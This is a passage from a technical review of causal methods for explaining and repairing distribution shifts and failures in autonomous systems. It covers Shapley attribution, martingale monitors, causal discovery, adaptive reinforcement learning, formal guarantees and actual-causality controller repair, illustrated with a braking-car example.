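A mechanism can change without harming a model's performance. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the change in performance among the mechanisms, as the late-braking example does. They keep the trained model fixed, replace the mechanisms in different combinations and calculate the model's average error for each combination. They then use Shapley values to calculate how much each mechanism's change contributed to the change in error. A negative contribution means that the mechanism's change improved the model's performance.

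Most of the combinations never occurred, so there is no data from them. Zhang and colleagues imitate them by reweighting the old data. For example, to imitate autumn weather with good tyres, we can weight each wet stop in the spring log by 5 (0.5 / 0.1) and each dry stop by 5/9 (0.5 / 0.9). Such ratios are too hard to work out by hand for images or long lists of measurements, so Zhang and colleagues train classifiers to tell old data from new and derive the weights from the classifiers' probabilities. Their estimated weights varied somewhat.

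Reweighting only works if the old data contain some examples of the new conditions. If the spring log contains no stop on ice, no weighting can make it represent an icy winter. The method also assumes that the causal graph is known and that every variable in it has been recorded. Zhang and colleagues give an example where the same rise in error could come from a change in X that affects Y or from a change in Y that affects X, so the attribution depends entirely on the direction of the arrow between them.

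For a realistic test, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to hospitals in the South. They removed some older patients from the training data to ensure that age would contribute to the shift, so the age difference was partly artificial. The model's Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Based on this result, they added older patients from the Midwest and retrained the model, which reduced its error in the South by 10.8%. This worked better than retraining on the merged data or on the 250 available Southern records alone.

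Later studies apply the same idea elsewhere. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses it for models that outline structures in medical scans. *ShapShift* (2026) divides a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the probabilities of readable subgroups. This makes the factors easier to understand, but the average prediction can change without any loss of accuracy. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) ranks the mechanisms that differ between two states of a system, without distinguishing between kinds of difference. For the car, such a method would identify P(L | W) as changed but could not tell worn tyres from worn brake pads unless the model had a variable for each.

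These studies concern predictors rather than controllers. A controller's actions affect what it observes next, so a causal graph for the car would have to include the car's own braking. Zhang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

The change may also lie in the machine's own software. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map with separate layers for the main subsystems, the parts of each subsystem and the environment. If the car's grip estimates fell, an engineer would first find which subsystem the fall came from, then look inside it for a cause such as a new software version or stale data. The engineer would consider the road and the weather only after ruling these out. If no known outside factor explains the fall either, the procedure returns "cannot determine". Allowing this answer is sensible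 because the Shapley formula always divides the whole change among the mechanisms in the model. The paper illustrates the proposal with a company that tries to keep its customers, but the proposal has not yet been tested.

### Monitors that bet on a change

The methods described so far compare two finished batches of data. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) looks for a change while the robot is in use. A martingale is a sequence of random numbers, such as a gambler's money over a series of fair bets, whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value.

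The monitor plays such a game against the assumption that nothing has changed. A small neural network receives two samples, such as two camera images, and guesses which is more recent. If old and new samples come from the same distribution, it can only be right half the time. After n guesses, of which S were correct, the monitor's value is

M = eˢ / ((1 + e) / 2)ⁿ

Each correct guess multiplies M by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54, so M stays the same on average if the network is right half the time. If the samples have changed, the network starts to guess correctly more often and M grows. The monitor raises an alert when M reaches 100, which takes at least 13 guesses, all of them correct. By Doob's inequality, the chance that M ever gets that high without a real change is at most 1%.

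To identify the kind of fault, Hindy and colleagues run several monitors at once on different parts of the system. In their main test, a simulated aircraft taxis along the centre of a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft has strayed and which way it points, and a conventional controller steers. One monitor checks the images and the other checks the estimates. A failing camera mainly changes the images, while a new airport with a wider runway also changes how far the aircraft strays, and therefore the estimates.

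Either change eventually sets off both monitors, so the diagnosis depends on which one raises an alert first. With a failing camera, the image monitor raised an alert after 15.5 samples on average and the other monitor after 26.2. At a new airport, the image monitor took 22.7 samples on average and the other took 16.4. The correct monitor was first in every trial in both cases. A third monitor, for changes in brightness, was first in 89% of the trials where the images became darker.

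Hindy and colleagues say their method finds the cause up to five times faster than earlier work, but the average alert times they report show a speed-up of between 1.4 and 3.2 times. On the runway, their monitors needed 14.9 samples to detect a failing camera and 21.7 to detect a new airport, while an older martingale method needed 38.1 and 62.8. For similar changes on a real robot that floats over a granite table, their monitors needed 23.5 and 18.2 samples, while the martingale method needed 31.9 and 58.3.

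The more important result is that the right diagnosis led to a much better repair. Before any shift, the mean squared error of the aircraft's position estimates was 0.17. Afterwards it depended on the repair as follows, where weighted retraining means retraining with extra weight on recent data:

| Shift | No repair | New camera | Weighted retraining | Ordinary retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing camera | 0.885 | 0.175 | 0.428 | 0.549 |
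| New airport | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.225 | 0.430 |

Retraining halved the error from a failing camera but left the faulty part in place. Replacing the camera barely helped at a new airport. In longer simulations, choosing repairs with the monitors prevented every crash, while a fixed schedule that made both repairs each time still averaged between 3.5 and 5.6 crashes per 1,000 steps.

The named causes are coarse, however. "Sensor degradation" could mean a dirty lens or a loose cable. A designer also has to anticipate each kind of fault and build a monitor for it, so an unforeseen fault will get the label of whichever monitor is triggered first. If a damaged nose wheel made the aircraft drift, the monitor on the position estimates might report a new airport, and the engineers would retrain a network that had nothing wrong with it.

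The monitors also track how often values occur, not how one variable depends on another. If the car had one monitor on its camera images and another on its stopping distances, both would raise alerts in a rainy autumn, whether or not the tyres were worn. A monitor that compared only stops on equally wet roads would be better at detecting worn tyres, because it would test the mechanism P(L | W) directly.

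### When nobody knows the causal graph

An engineer can draw the causal graph for a car's brakes from physics, but this isn't possible for every system. Causal discovery tries to recover the graph from data. Most methods assume that the data come from one fixed distribution, so a shift can cause errors. For example, over a year a car's tyres lose tread while its camera lens collects scratches. In the pooled records, low tread is correlated with a scratched lens, so an algorithm may connect the two although neither affects the other.

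Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, solve this by adding time to the graph as an extra variable. Their method, CD-NOD, can also use a label for each place or data set. *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA* (2019) outlines the method's steps for two variables. The algorithm first tests whether each variable depends on time, both by itself and given the other variable. If a variable depends on time in both tests, its mechanism has changed. The algorithm then tests whether the two variables still depend on each other given the time. Tread and scratches don't, so the algorithm removes the false link between them.

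The changes then help to reveal the direction of the remaining links. If rain and tyre wear vary independently from month to month, P(W) and P(L | W) do too. In the reversed product, P(L) and P(W | L) tend to rise together in a wet month, as in the example where only the weather changed. CD-NOD looks for the direction in which the factors vary independently, and this requires data from many periods or places.

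Perry and colleagues use a simpler rule. For each possible graph, they count how many factors changed between each pair of data sets and add up the counts. The correct graph has the lowest total, although others may tie with it if there are too few data sets. For example, a car might have data from three months of driving: a dry month with good tyres, a wet month with good tyres and a wet month with worn tyres. If wetness causes late braking, one factor changes between the first and second months, one between the second and third, and two between the first and third, for a total of four. With the arrow reversed, both factors change every time, and the total is six. The first and third months alone would not be enough to determine the direction, because both mechanisms changed between them.

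All of this depends on assumptions that can fail on the road:

- **No hidden common causes**, except those that depend only on the period or place. Mountain roads are both wetter and steeper, so a log that omits the slope will exaggerate the effect of rain.
- **No exact cancellation.** If new brake software shortens stops by as much as worn tyres lengthen them, the data show no change at all.
- **Independent changes.** A fleet that changes its tyres at the start of the rainy season breaks this assumption.

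Newer methods relax some requirements. *SpaceTime* (2025) finds the graph and the moments of change together, so nobody has to mark the periods in advance. *TTCD* (2026) applies a transformer, a type of neural network, to data that change over time, but its proof that the data determine the graph still needs assumptions about cancellation and the form of the noise. Huang and colleagues tested CD-NOD on synthetic data, brain scans and stock prices, not on robots. AdaRL and CSR apply related ideas to reinforcement learning, where the aim is to adapt a controller.

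An adaptive controller complicates these methods. When the tyres wear and the car learns to brake earlier, its braking mechanism changes because the tyres did, so the two changes are not independent. The car can avoid some of this confusion by logging every controller update, so that the analysis can treat the controller's version as a known cause of the car's behaviour.

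## How does a causal model help to choose an adaptation and explain the choice?

A diagnosis identifies the mechanism that changed, but the system still has to choose a response. A causal model can predict the result of each response before the system tries it. The system replaces the old mechanism in the model with the new one, treats each possible response as an intervention, and compares the predicted outcomes with the requirement. It bases its choice on this comparison, so the comparison also explains the choice.

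Suppose the braking car has found that its tyres are worn, and rain is on the way. As before, grip is 0.5 on a damp road and 0.4 on a wet one. The car must be able to stop before an obstacle on both, and it can change its top speed, the distance at which it starts to brake, or both:

| Response | Damp road | Wet road | Longer trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, brake from 35 m (no change) | 6 m too far | 16 m too far | – |
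| 20 m/s, brake from 45 m | 4 m to spare | 6 m too far | – |
| 18 m/s, brake from 35 m | 2 m to spare | 6 m too far | 11% |
| 18 m/s, brake from 45 m | 12 m to spare | 4 m to spare | 11% |
| 16 m/s, brake from 35 m | 9 m to spare | 2 m to spare | 25% |

Only the last two responses work on both roads, and 18 metres per second gives a shorter trip. But rain also affects the camera. If the camera can only detect obstacles up to 40 metres ahead in the rain, the car cannot start to brake at 45 metres, and from 18 metres per second it would overshoot by about a metre. It should therefore slow to 16 metres per second. If the causal model had no arrow from rain to the camera's range, the car would have wrongly chosen 18.

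The report to an engineer could read: "The tyres are worn. At 20 metres per second, the car would overshoot by 6 metres on a damp road and 16 metres on a wet one. At 16 metres per second, it will stop with 2 metres to spare on a wet road. Driving at 18 metres per second and braking earlier would be quicker, but the camera's range is too short in the rain." This report includes all four claims of a full justification. It is faithful to the decision because its numbers come from the calculation that produced the decision. It could still be wrong about the road if the grip estimates are wrong.

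If the diagnosis is uncertain, the car can repeat the comparison for each possible cause. With good tyres, it would stop from 16 metres per second in 26 metres on a wet road, so this speed is safe either way. A wrong diagnosis would then only delay the car, but the explanation should include both possible causes.

### Recording a change in a few numbers

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, built a controller that adapts when the system re-estimates a few numbers, which they call change factors. They train it in several versions of an environment, or domains, which differ in something such as gravity. A single model predicts the next state s, the observation o and the reward r in all of them:

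sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, θˢ, noise)

oₜ = g(sₜ, θᵒ, noise)

rₜ = h(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, θʳ, noise)

Here, a is the action, and θˢ, θᵒ and θʳ are the change factors for dynamics, sensing and the task. The change factors vary only between domains, while the functions f, g and h are the same in every domain. The model also stores a causal graph as a set of switches that determine which variables enter each function. For the braking car, worn tyres would change θˢ, a scratched lens would change θᵒ, and a request for gentler stops would change θʳ.

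The graph helps to determine which changes matter to the controller. A state variable or change factor matters if it affects the reward, either directly or through a chain of state variables. If late stops lower the reward, the controller needs the tyre factor. It does not need a factor for the outside temperature if this only affects a cabin display.

Under this definition, the controller never needs the sensing factor θᵒ, because the car should brake the same way even if the same road produces a different image. The model still needs θᵒ to infer the state from the image. Leaving θᵒ out of the controller assumes that the model can infer the state well enough. This assumption can fail in fog. Fog affects only what the camera records, but the car should still slow down because the model cannot infer what is ahead.

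AdaRL first collects data in the training domains by taking random actions. It then fits the model, with penalties that favour fewer arrows and smaller differences between domains. Next, it trains one controller for all the domains by deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action. The controller takes the relevant state variables and change factors as inputs. In a new domain, AdaRL estimates only the change factors, using a few samples, and passes them to the controller, which needs no further training.

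Huang and colleagues tested AdaRL on CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and on the video game Pong. For example, they trained CartPole controllers with gravity set to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, then tested them at 15 and 55. With 50 samples from the new domain, the mean scores were as follows:

| Test | Fixed controller | Best rival | AdaRL without the graph | AdaRL | Trained in the new domain |
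|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity 15 | 1,098.5 | 1,647.4 | 1,940.5 | 2,217.6 | 2,486.1 |
| CartPole, gravity 55 | 204.6 | 434.5 | 439.5 | 508.3 | 693.9 |
| Pong, rotation within the training range | 6.2 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 18.7 |
| Pong, rotation outside the training range | 6.4 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 19.9 |

AdaRL had the highest mean score of the adaptive methods in all four tests, and its graph seems to have helped, but the scores varied widely. AdaRL's lead over the rival methods was statistically significant at gravity 55 but not at gravity 15, where its standard deviation was 982. The advantage also shrank with more data. When the controllers worked from images and had 10,000 samples, a rival called PSM scored 457 at gravity 55, compared with 411 for AdaRL.

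What AdaRL can observe limits how much its factors reveal about the source of a change. If it can observe the state directly, it can use the data to identify which state variables have changed mechanisms, provided that no effects cancel exactly. With images alone, several explanations may remain. For example, if the images change but the relationship between actions and rewards does not, either the sensing changed or something visible but irrelevant to the reward began to move differently. The explanation also depends on the choice of model. Huang and colleagues count the rotation of the Pong image as a change in dynamics, but on a real robot a tilted camera could produce the same image.

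AdaRL also assumes that the factors stay constant within each domain, but tyres wear gradually. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to conditions that change over time, again with separate factors for separate changes.

### When the model lacks a variable

A new value for an existing factor cannot represent every change. If someone attaches a trailer to the car, the trailer's angle affects how the car moves, but the old model has no variable for it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, developed a successor to AdaRL, called CSR, that can add variables. It works in three steps:

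1. CSR re-estimates the change factors and keeps the rest of the model frozen. If the model then predicts observations at least as well as it did in the original task, CSR keeps the old controller and gives it the new factors.
2. If the prediction error remains too high, CSR adds state variables, retrains the model and adjusts the controller to use them.
3. It removes variables that affect neither the observations, the reward nor another state variable. It can restore them if a later task needs them.

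CSR decides how many variables to add by running a search that rewards a lower prediction error and subtracts a small penalty for each new variable. The third step happens during training, because a penalty on arrows pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

Yang and colleagues tested CSR on a series of CartPole tasks with a maximum score of 500. They compared it with AdaRL and with Dreamer, which also learns a model of its environment but has no causal graph:

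| Task | What changed | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (original task) | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| 2 | Cart mass and gravity | 397.6 | 468.0 | 500.0 |
| 3 | Friction on the track | 311.6 | 410.0 | 500.0 |
| 4 | More choices of force | 356.3 | 407.5 | 500.0 |

CSR needed 50,000 steps of data to learn the original task, but only 2,000 to adapt to the new mass and gravity, 4,000 for the friction and 10,000 for the extra forces. AdaRL adapted to the new mass and gravity in 4,000 steps but did not fully adapt to the friction or the extra forces, as we would expect from a method that cannot add variables.

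CSR also had the highest mean score on five Atari games with varying modes and difficulty levels. AdaRL scored slightly below Dreamer on four of the five, so change factors alone gave no clear advantage there. Each of these results is an average of only five runs, and scores on some games varied widely.

CSR would be too slow to help a car in traffic because its search has to train models with different numbers of new variables. Even without a search, training from scratch took almost four hours on CartPole and about four days on CoinRun, a platform game with new enemies at harder levels. Yang and colleagues also leave gradual changes to future work.

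### Are the factors explanations?

CSR's decision about whether to add variables could form part of an explanation, because it distinguishes a new value of a known condition from something the model could not represent. But a low prediction error does not prove that CSR has identified the right factor, because weaker brakes and a heavier load might fit the data equally well.

In the AdaRL experiments, the learned factor for gravity was roughly a linear function of true gravity. The factor for cart mass also followed the true mass, but not linearly. The paper's main text describes the relationship for image noise as linear, while its appendix describes it as only monotonic, meaning that the factor always rises or always falls as the noise increases. Yang and colleagues also found a monotonic relationship in their simulations. However, their proof that the factors can be identified from the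 data requires linear dynamics, and even then each factor can be identified only up to an unknown change of scale. So if the car's tyre factor rose from 0.2 to 0.6, grip might have fallen slightly or by half.

The variables that CSR adds are even harder to interpret because they have no names. In CartPole, where the new physical quantity was track friction, the search added four variables on average. Some may have represented the coloured segments that marked friction levels in the images.

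Both papers describe their approach as interpretable. Their evidence is that the learned factors follow the true values in a simulator. Neither tested whether the factors help people understand an adaptation or make better decisions about it.

An engineer could make a factor more useful by calibrating it, which for the car would mean driving with tyres of known tread depth and recording the factor each time. AdaRL also has the parts needed to test whether the old behaviour would have failed. The engineer could simulate the car and road with the factor for worn tyres, but give the controller the factor for good ones. If the simulated car overshoots, but stops in time when the controller receives the factor for worn tyres, the comparison supports the adaptation.

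### Choosing what to monitor

A causal graph can also help to decide which variables an adaptive system should monitor. *CRAFTER* (Hajj Hassan, Conan and colleagues, 2026) uses one for this purpose in networks of connected devices, not in a physical controller. In its main test, software allocates bandwidth and computing power in an emulated Louvre with 112 devices in seven exhibition halls.

The emulator produced data on 1,560 configurations with different days, times, visitor numbers, bandwidths and computing resources. CRAFTER then used the PC algorithm to find a causal graph. This algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between two variables if they are independent once certain other variables are held fixed. It then works out the direction of the remaining links from the pattern of independence and any expert knowledge. Hajj Hassan and colleagues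 advise experts to check the resulting graph.

In CRAFTER, a component called the Performance Explainer shows the graph to experts, and another component uses it to choose the variables that a reinforcement learning agent observes. Because visitors affect the response time, the agent can add capacity as the museum fills up, before messages slow down. Similarly, a car could slow down when rain starts, before its first late stop.

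The claimed gain of 25% is in mean reward over 100 evaluation episodes, for an agent that observes the day, the time and the number of visitors compared with one that observes only service metrics, such as bandwidth and resource use. Hajj Hassan and colleagues also compared response times with those of a decision tree and a genetic algorithm. The most demanding application, a virtual museum, had a limit of 20 milliseconds. CRAFTER stayed within this limit all week, while the agent with only service metrics exceeded 35 milliseconds at busy times, the decision tree reached 47 and the genetic algorithm 49.

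These results do not isolate the benefit of the causal graph. CRAFTER's agent had information about visitors that the other agent lacked, and a designer might well have included it without causal analysis. A fairer test would give the other agent every available variable, or the same number of variables selected by correlation.

The graph shows which factors have an influence but not how large it is. Hajj Hassan and colleagues leave measuring causal effects to future work, so an administrator cannot use the graph to predict how much time an extra 100 megabits per second would save. The graph also does not explain why the agent chose one allocation over another.

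One arrow in the graph is also doubtful. The paper calls the day of the week a direct cause of response time because the day affects the number of visitors, but that reasoning would make it an indirect cause. If the museum admitted only as many people on Saturdays as on Mondays, an indirect effect through visitors would disappear, whereas a direct arrow implies that responses could still be slower on Saturdays.

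Hajj Hassan and colleagues also generated graphs from three real-world data sets. One data set came from a mobile robot, but the requirements concerned its network speed and delay, not its movement.

### A counterfactual about a predictor is not one about the world

A planner may have too many possible settings to simulate them all. Camilli (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-adaptation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposes a shortcut called CSA-Φ, which uses classifiers trained in advance to evaluate whether a system meets its requirements. Counterfactual explanations of these classifiers then guide the adaptation. Camilli reports that CSA-Φ is significantly more efficient than the selected baselines.

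A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's prediction is a change to the inputs, usually a small one, that would reverse the prediction. If a classifier predicts that the car will overshoot from 20 metres per second but not from 18, "reduce the speed to 18" explains the prediction and also suggests an adaptation. Explanations in the form of rules can also narrow the search for an adaptation. If the classifier predicts an overshoot whenever grip is below 0.5 and the speed is above 18, the planner need not try those combinations.

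But these explanations describe the classifier, and the road may behave differently. Suppose the classifier uses the speed of the windscreen wipers as an input, because fast wipers usually mean a wet road. The classifier may well have predicted a safe stop if the wipers had been off, but switching them off would not dry the road.

A classifier can also be wrong about settings that do affect the outcome. Suppose a fleet drives more slowly on icy roads but still stops late more often there. A classifier that has speed but not ice among its inputs will associate lower speeds with late stops. A car that followed its counterfactual would therefore speed up.

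Another problem is that a search may change one input and leave the others as they were. A lower speed would keep the brakes cooler, but the search might lower the speed without changing the recorded brake temperature. The classifier would then evaluate a combination of speed and temperature that the car would never reach.

A classifier's counterfactual better predicts what will happen on the road if the classifier is trained on trials that set the speed independently of the road conditions, for example in a simulator. The search for the counterfactual must also change only settings that the system controls and update everything that depends on them. Even then, a distribution shift can make the classifier out of date. If its training data include only good tyres, it may predict that 18 metres per second is slow enough on a wet road, although the car with worn tyres would overshoot. A sensible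 compromise is to use the classifier to find a possible adaptation, then test it in a causal model that includes the new tyre condition.

Explaining one particular stop is even harder, because a classifier's prediction is based on what tends to happen in similar-looking stops, and those may differ from this one in details that nobody recorded.

### What a formal guarantee adds

Simulating each response once may miss a rare failure. A formal guarantee gives an upper limit, calculated from a model, on the probability of failure over a stated period. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) applies such guarantees to systems outside their operational design domain, the conditions in which they are specified to work. Its method, SAVE, adapts the controller of a simulated autonomous ship that has to avoid other vessels.

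SAVE divides the ship's surroundings into situations, such as "no vessels of type A, few of type B, little time before a collision". Test data give the probability of moving from each situation to any other, or to a failure. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability of a failure within the next 50 situations.

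During the voyage, SAVE updates these probabilities from new observations. If the risk of failure exceeds the limit, SAVE finds the situation that exceeds it by the most and makes that situation an end state, so that the modelled ship goes no further. It then recalculates the risk and repeats the process until the requirement is met or it has excluded the maximum number of situations, which was four in the experiments. In practice, the ship makes an emergency stop when it enters an excluded situation.

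Vázquez and colleagues report preliminary results for 20 variants in which random changes to the transition probabilities caused a fixed controller to violate the requirements. SAVE avoided violations in 14 of them. However, the requirements were very lax. The probability of having too little time to react had to stay below 99% over 50 situations, and the probability of a near-collision had to stay below 95%.

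The guarantee also depends on what the model assumes about an emergency stop. Suppose a ship can have a near-collision only in a crowded strait. If SAVE makes the strait an end state, the predicted risk of a near-collision falls to zero, because the model includes no events after the ship stops. But the real ship could still have a near-collision, because it is stationary in the strait while other vessels are moving.

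Within these limits, a guarantee strengthens the claim that the new behaviour will meet the requirement. SAVE also records which situations it excluded and by how much each exceeded the limit, so an engineer can find a specific reason for every emergency stop. However, SAVE does not identify what changed, and neither does a switch to a fallback controller, because faster traffic and a fault in the ship's steering could lead to the same emergency stop.

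For the braking car, a guarantee over many stops could change the choice of speed. Suppose grip varies from one damp road to the next, so that the car overshoots in 1% of stops from 18 metres per second and 0.1% of stops from 16. Both speeds may look safe for a single stop, but over 50 independent stops the probability of at least one overshoot is about 40% at 18 metres per second and 5% at 16.

These figures hold only while grip on damp roads stays within the range the model assumes. The explanation should state this range so that the car can check it against later stops. If grip falls below the range, the guarantee no longer applies, and the car has to compare its options again.

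## How can a particular failure be traced to its causes and repaired?

An investigator can test whether something caused a particular failure by asking whether the failure would still have happened without it. In the example from last Tuesday, the car overshot by 6 metres on a damp road with worn tyres. It would have stopped in time with good tyres, so the worn tyres were a cause. This test works for many failures, but it can miss a cause when a second one would have produced the same failure if the first had been absent.

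Suppose the car brakes too late and hits a crate, which stops it before it reaches a second crate just behind the first. Without the first crate, the car would still have collided with the second, so the simple test implies that the first crate did not cause the collision, even though it is the only thing the car hit. Philosophers call this preemption. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) retells David Lewis's well-known version, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it first.

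### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined an actual cause in a way that handles preemption. Let X be the suspected cause, x its actual value and φ the outcome. We divide the other variables into W, whose values we may change to create different circumstances, and Z, which contains the rest. As Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, restate the definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets these conditions:

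- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2(a): For some choice of W and some values x′ and w, setting X to x′ and W to w prevents φ.
- AC2(b): If W stays at w but X returns to x, φ happens again. It must also happen if we hold any of the variables in Z at their actual values.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the conditions above.

To apply this to the crates, let A and B be 1 if the first and second crates are on the road. Three equations describe the collision:

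hits first = A

hits second = B and not (hits first)

collision = (hits first) or (hits second)

The first crate meets AC1 because it was there and the car collided. For AC2(a), we remove the second crate, and the car then collides only if the first crate is present. For AC2(b), we put the first crate back and leave the second one out. The car collides again, even if we hold "hits first" at 1 and "hits second" at 0, their actual values. AC3 holds because the cause is a single variable and can't be reduced further.

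The second crate passes AC2(a) in the same way, if we remove the first crate, but it fails AC2(b). With only the second crate on the road, AC2(b) requires the collision to still happen when we hold "hits second" at its actual value, which is 0 because the car never touched that crate. Holding it at 0 prevents the collision. No other choice of circumstances satisfies both conditions, so the second crate was not a cause.

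Which crate counts as a cause depends on the variables in the model. If we leave out which crate the car hit and write only "collision = A or B", the two crates become interchangeable and the definition counts both as causes. An investigator therefore needs a record of how the failure happened as well as a list of the conditions.

### Degrees of responsibility

Responsibility measures how much would have had to change to prevent the outcome. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable's responsibility as 1 divided by the number of variables in the smallest actual cause that contains it, or 0 if no cause contains it.

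On Tuesday, good tyres alone would have prevented the overshoot, so the worn tyres have a responsibility of 1. If the road had been wet, the car with worn tyres would have needed 51 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Either good tyres or a damp road would have cut this to 41 metres, which is still too far. If the road could not have been drier than damp, preventing the overshoot would have required both changes, so the tyres and the wetness each have a responsibility of 1/2.

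Yaacov and colleagues use a simplified form of Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition, in which the tyres and the wetness together are one cause. Under the original definition, each is a cause by itself, because we may change the other as a circumstance when we test it.

If five conditions were all necessary for a collision, each has a responsibility of 1. Responsibilities are therefore not shares of the blame, unlike the Shapley values that divided the rise in late braking between weather and tyres.

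### Causal repair of a learned controller

Lu and colleagues apply the Halpern–Pearl definition to a learned controller. They treat the controller as a table of inputs and outputs, and look for the entries that caused a failure. Their method needs a simulator that can run the whole system with any replacement controller and report whether it meets the requirement. It works in four steps:

1. It divides the possible inputs and outputs into cells and replaces the controller with a table that gives one output cell for each input cell. It makes the cells smaller until the table represents the controller closely and fails in the simulator as the controller did.
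2. It fills in tables at random and simulates each one until it finds a table that meets the requirement.
3. It moves this table back towards the original one small step at a time, and keeps each step only if the system still meets the requirement.
4. It reports the original entries that still differ as the actual cause, and the new entries as the repair.

The causal model represents each output as a series of yes-or-no variables, such as "in this input cell, the output is at least 0.3". A larger change in the output flips more of these variables. The minimality condition AC3 therefore favours smaller changes to the outputs as well as changes to fewer cells.

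Lu and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it first has to climb the left slope to gain momentum. At each time step t,

pos(t + 1) = pos(t) + vel(t)

vel(t + 1) = vel(t) + 0.0015 · ctrl(t) − 0.0025 · cos(3 · pos(t))

ctrl(t) = f(pos(t), vel(t))

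The learned controller f outputs a value between −1 (full power left) and 1 (full power right). The cosine term represents gravity on the slope. The car starts at rest at position −0.5 and must reach 0.45 before step 110.

The trained network failed. The method split position into 18 intervals and velocity into 14, giving 252 input cells, and split the output into 20 cells. The random search found three tables that succeeded, and all three still succeeded after the method moved them back towards the original. In the table that Lu and colleagues describe in detail, 153 of the 252 input cells had new outputs. They conclude that the network's outputs in those 153 cells were the actual cause of the failure.

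That is 61% of the table, so the explanation is not much more specific than saying that the controller was bad. It also seems to include unnecessary changes. The car uses one output per time step, and a successful run has fewer than 110 steps, so at least 43 of the 153 changed cells played no part in the repaired run. Restoring their original outputs would not have affected it. This conflicts with AC3, although Lu and colleagues offer a proof that their method always returns an actual cause. The conflict probably arises because the third step tries to undo each change only once. A change may be necessary when it is tested but become unnecessary after later steps send the car along a different path.

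The mountain car failed without any distribution shift. Its hill and engine stayed the same, and only the network was at fault. For the car with worn tyres, the same method would still trace the failure to the controller, because the tyres would be part of the simulator and not among the variables the method can change. It would identify the brake commands at certain speeds and distances as the cause of the overshoot. This would be correct, since braking earlier would have prevented the overshoot, but it would not show that the tyres needed replacing.

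### What a failed search shows

If the random search finds no successful table, Lu and colleagues conclude with high confidence that the controller did not cause the failure. They calculate the necessary number of samples as

N = (1/p − 1) · z²

where p is an upper limit on the fraction of tables that succeed, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.001, N is 3,838. If that many random tables all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one table in a thousand would succeed.

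This statistical result is sound, but it does not rule out the controller as the cause of the failure. With 252 input cells and 20 possible outputs for each, there are 20²⁵², or about 7 × 10³²⁷, possible tables. A thousandth of them is still about 7 × 10³²⁴ tables, any one of which would be a repair. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny fraction of such a large number can still be very large.

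A random search can miss even a simple repair. Suppose the braking car would have stopped in time if its controller had chosen the one correct brake level out of 20 in each of three particular cells, whatever it did in the others. A random table would then have a 1 in 8,000 chance of working, and a search of 3,838 random tables would have a 62% chance of finding none that worked. The engineers might then look for a fault in the brakes, even though correcting three table entries would have prevented the failure.

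A search that starts from the existing controller and changes a few cells at a time would find such repairs more easily. Lu and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the requirement to guide the search.

### Preserving what already works

The mountain-car repair covers a single starting point, and the new controller might fail from others where the old one succeeded. A follow-up paper, *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023), addresses this problem. Its example is a care robot that has to reach a patient's bed quickly after an alarm. The robot is too slow only when it starts from the kitchen, but a repair for the kitchen could make it fail from the living room.

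Their method, called ISAR, divides the possible starting states into regions. It protects those where a formal verifier can prove that the controller succeeds from every starting state, and tries to repair those where sample runs fail. It makes random changes to the network's parameters and scores each new version by

mean of ρ over the failing samples + λ · mean of log ρ over the protected samples

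where ρ measures how comfortably a run meets the requirement and is negative if the run fails, and λ sets the weight of the protected samples. The logarithm falls steeply as ρ approaches zero, so a change that brings a protected run close to failure gets a low score. ISAR sometimes accepts a slightly worse score to avoid getting stuck, but it rejects any change that makes a protected sample fail.

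In the main test, a simulated underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its 2,000 starting regions fell into three groups:

| Controller | Proved correct | No failure found, but no proof | Failure found | Proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 141 | 963 | 896 | – |
| Repaired without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 |
| Repaired with ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 |

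Both repairs removed the observed failures from 730 of the 896 failing regions, so protection did not reduce the number of regions repaired here. A region counted as repaired if 100 sample runs from it all succeeded, but the verifier could prove success in only 32 more regions than before. On a version of the mountain car, ISAR repaired 23.5% of the failing regions.

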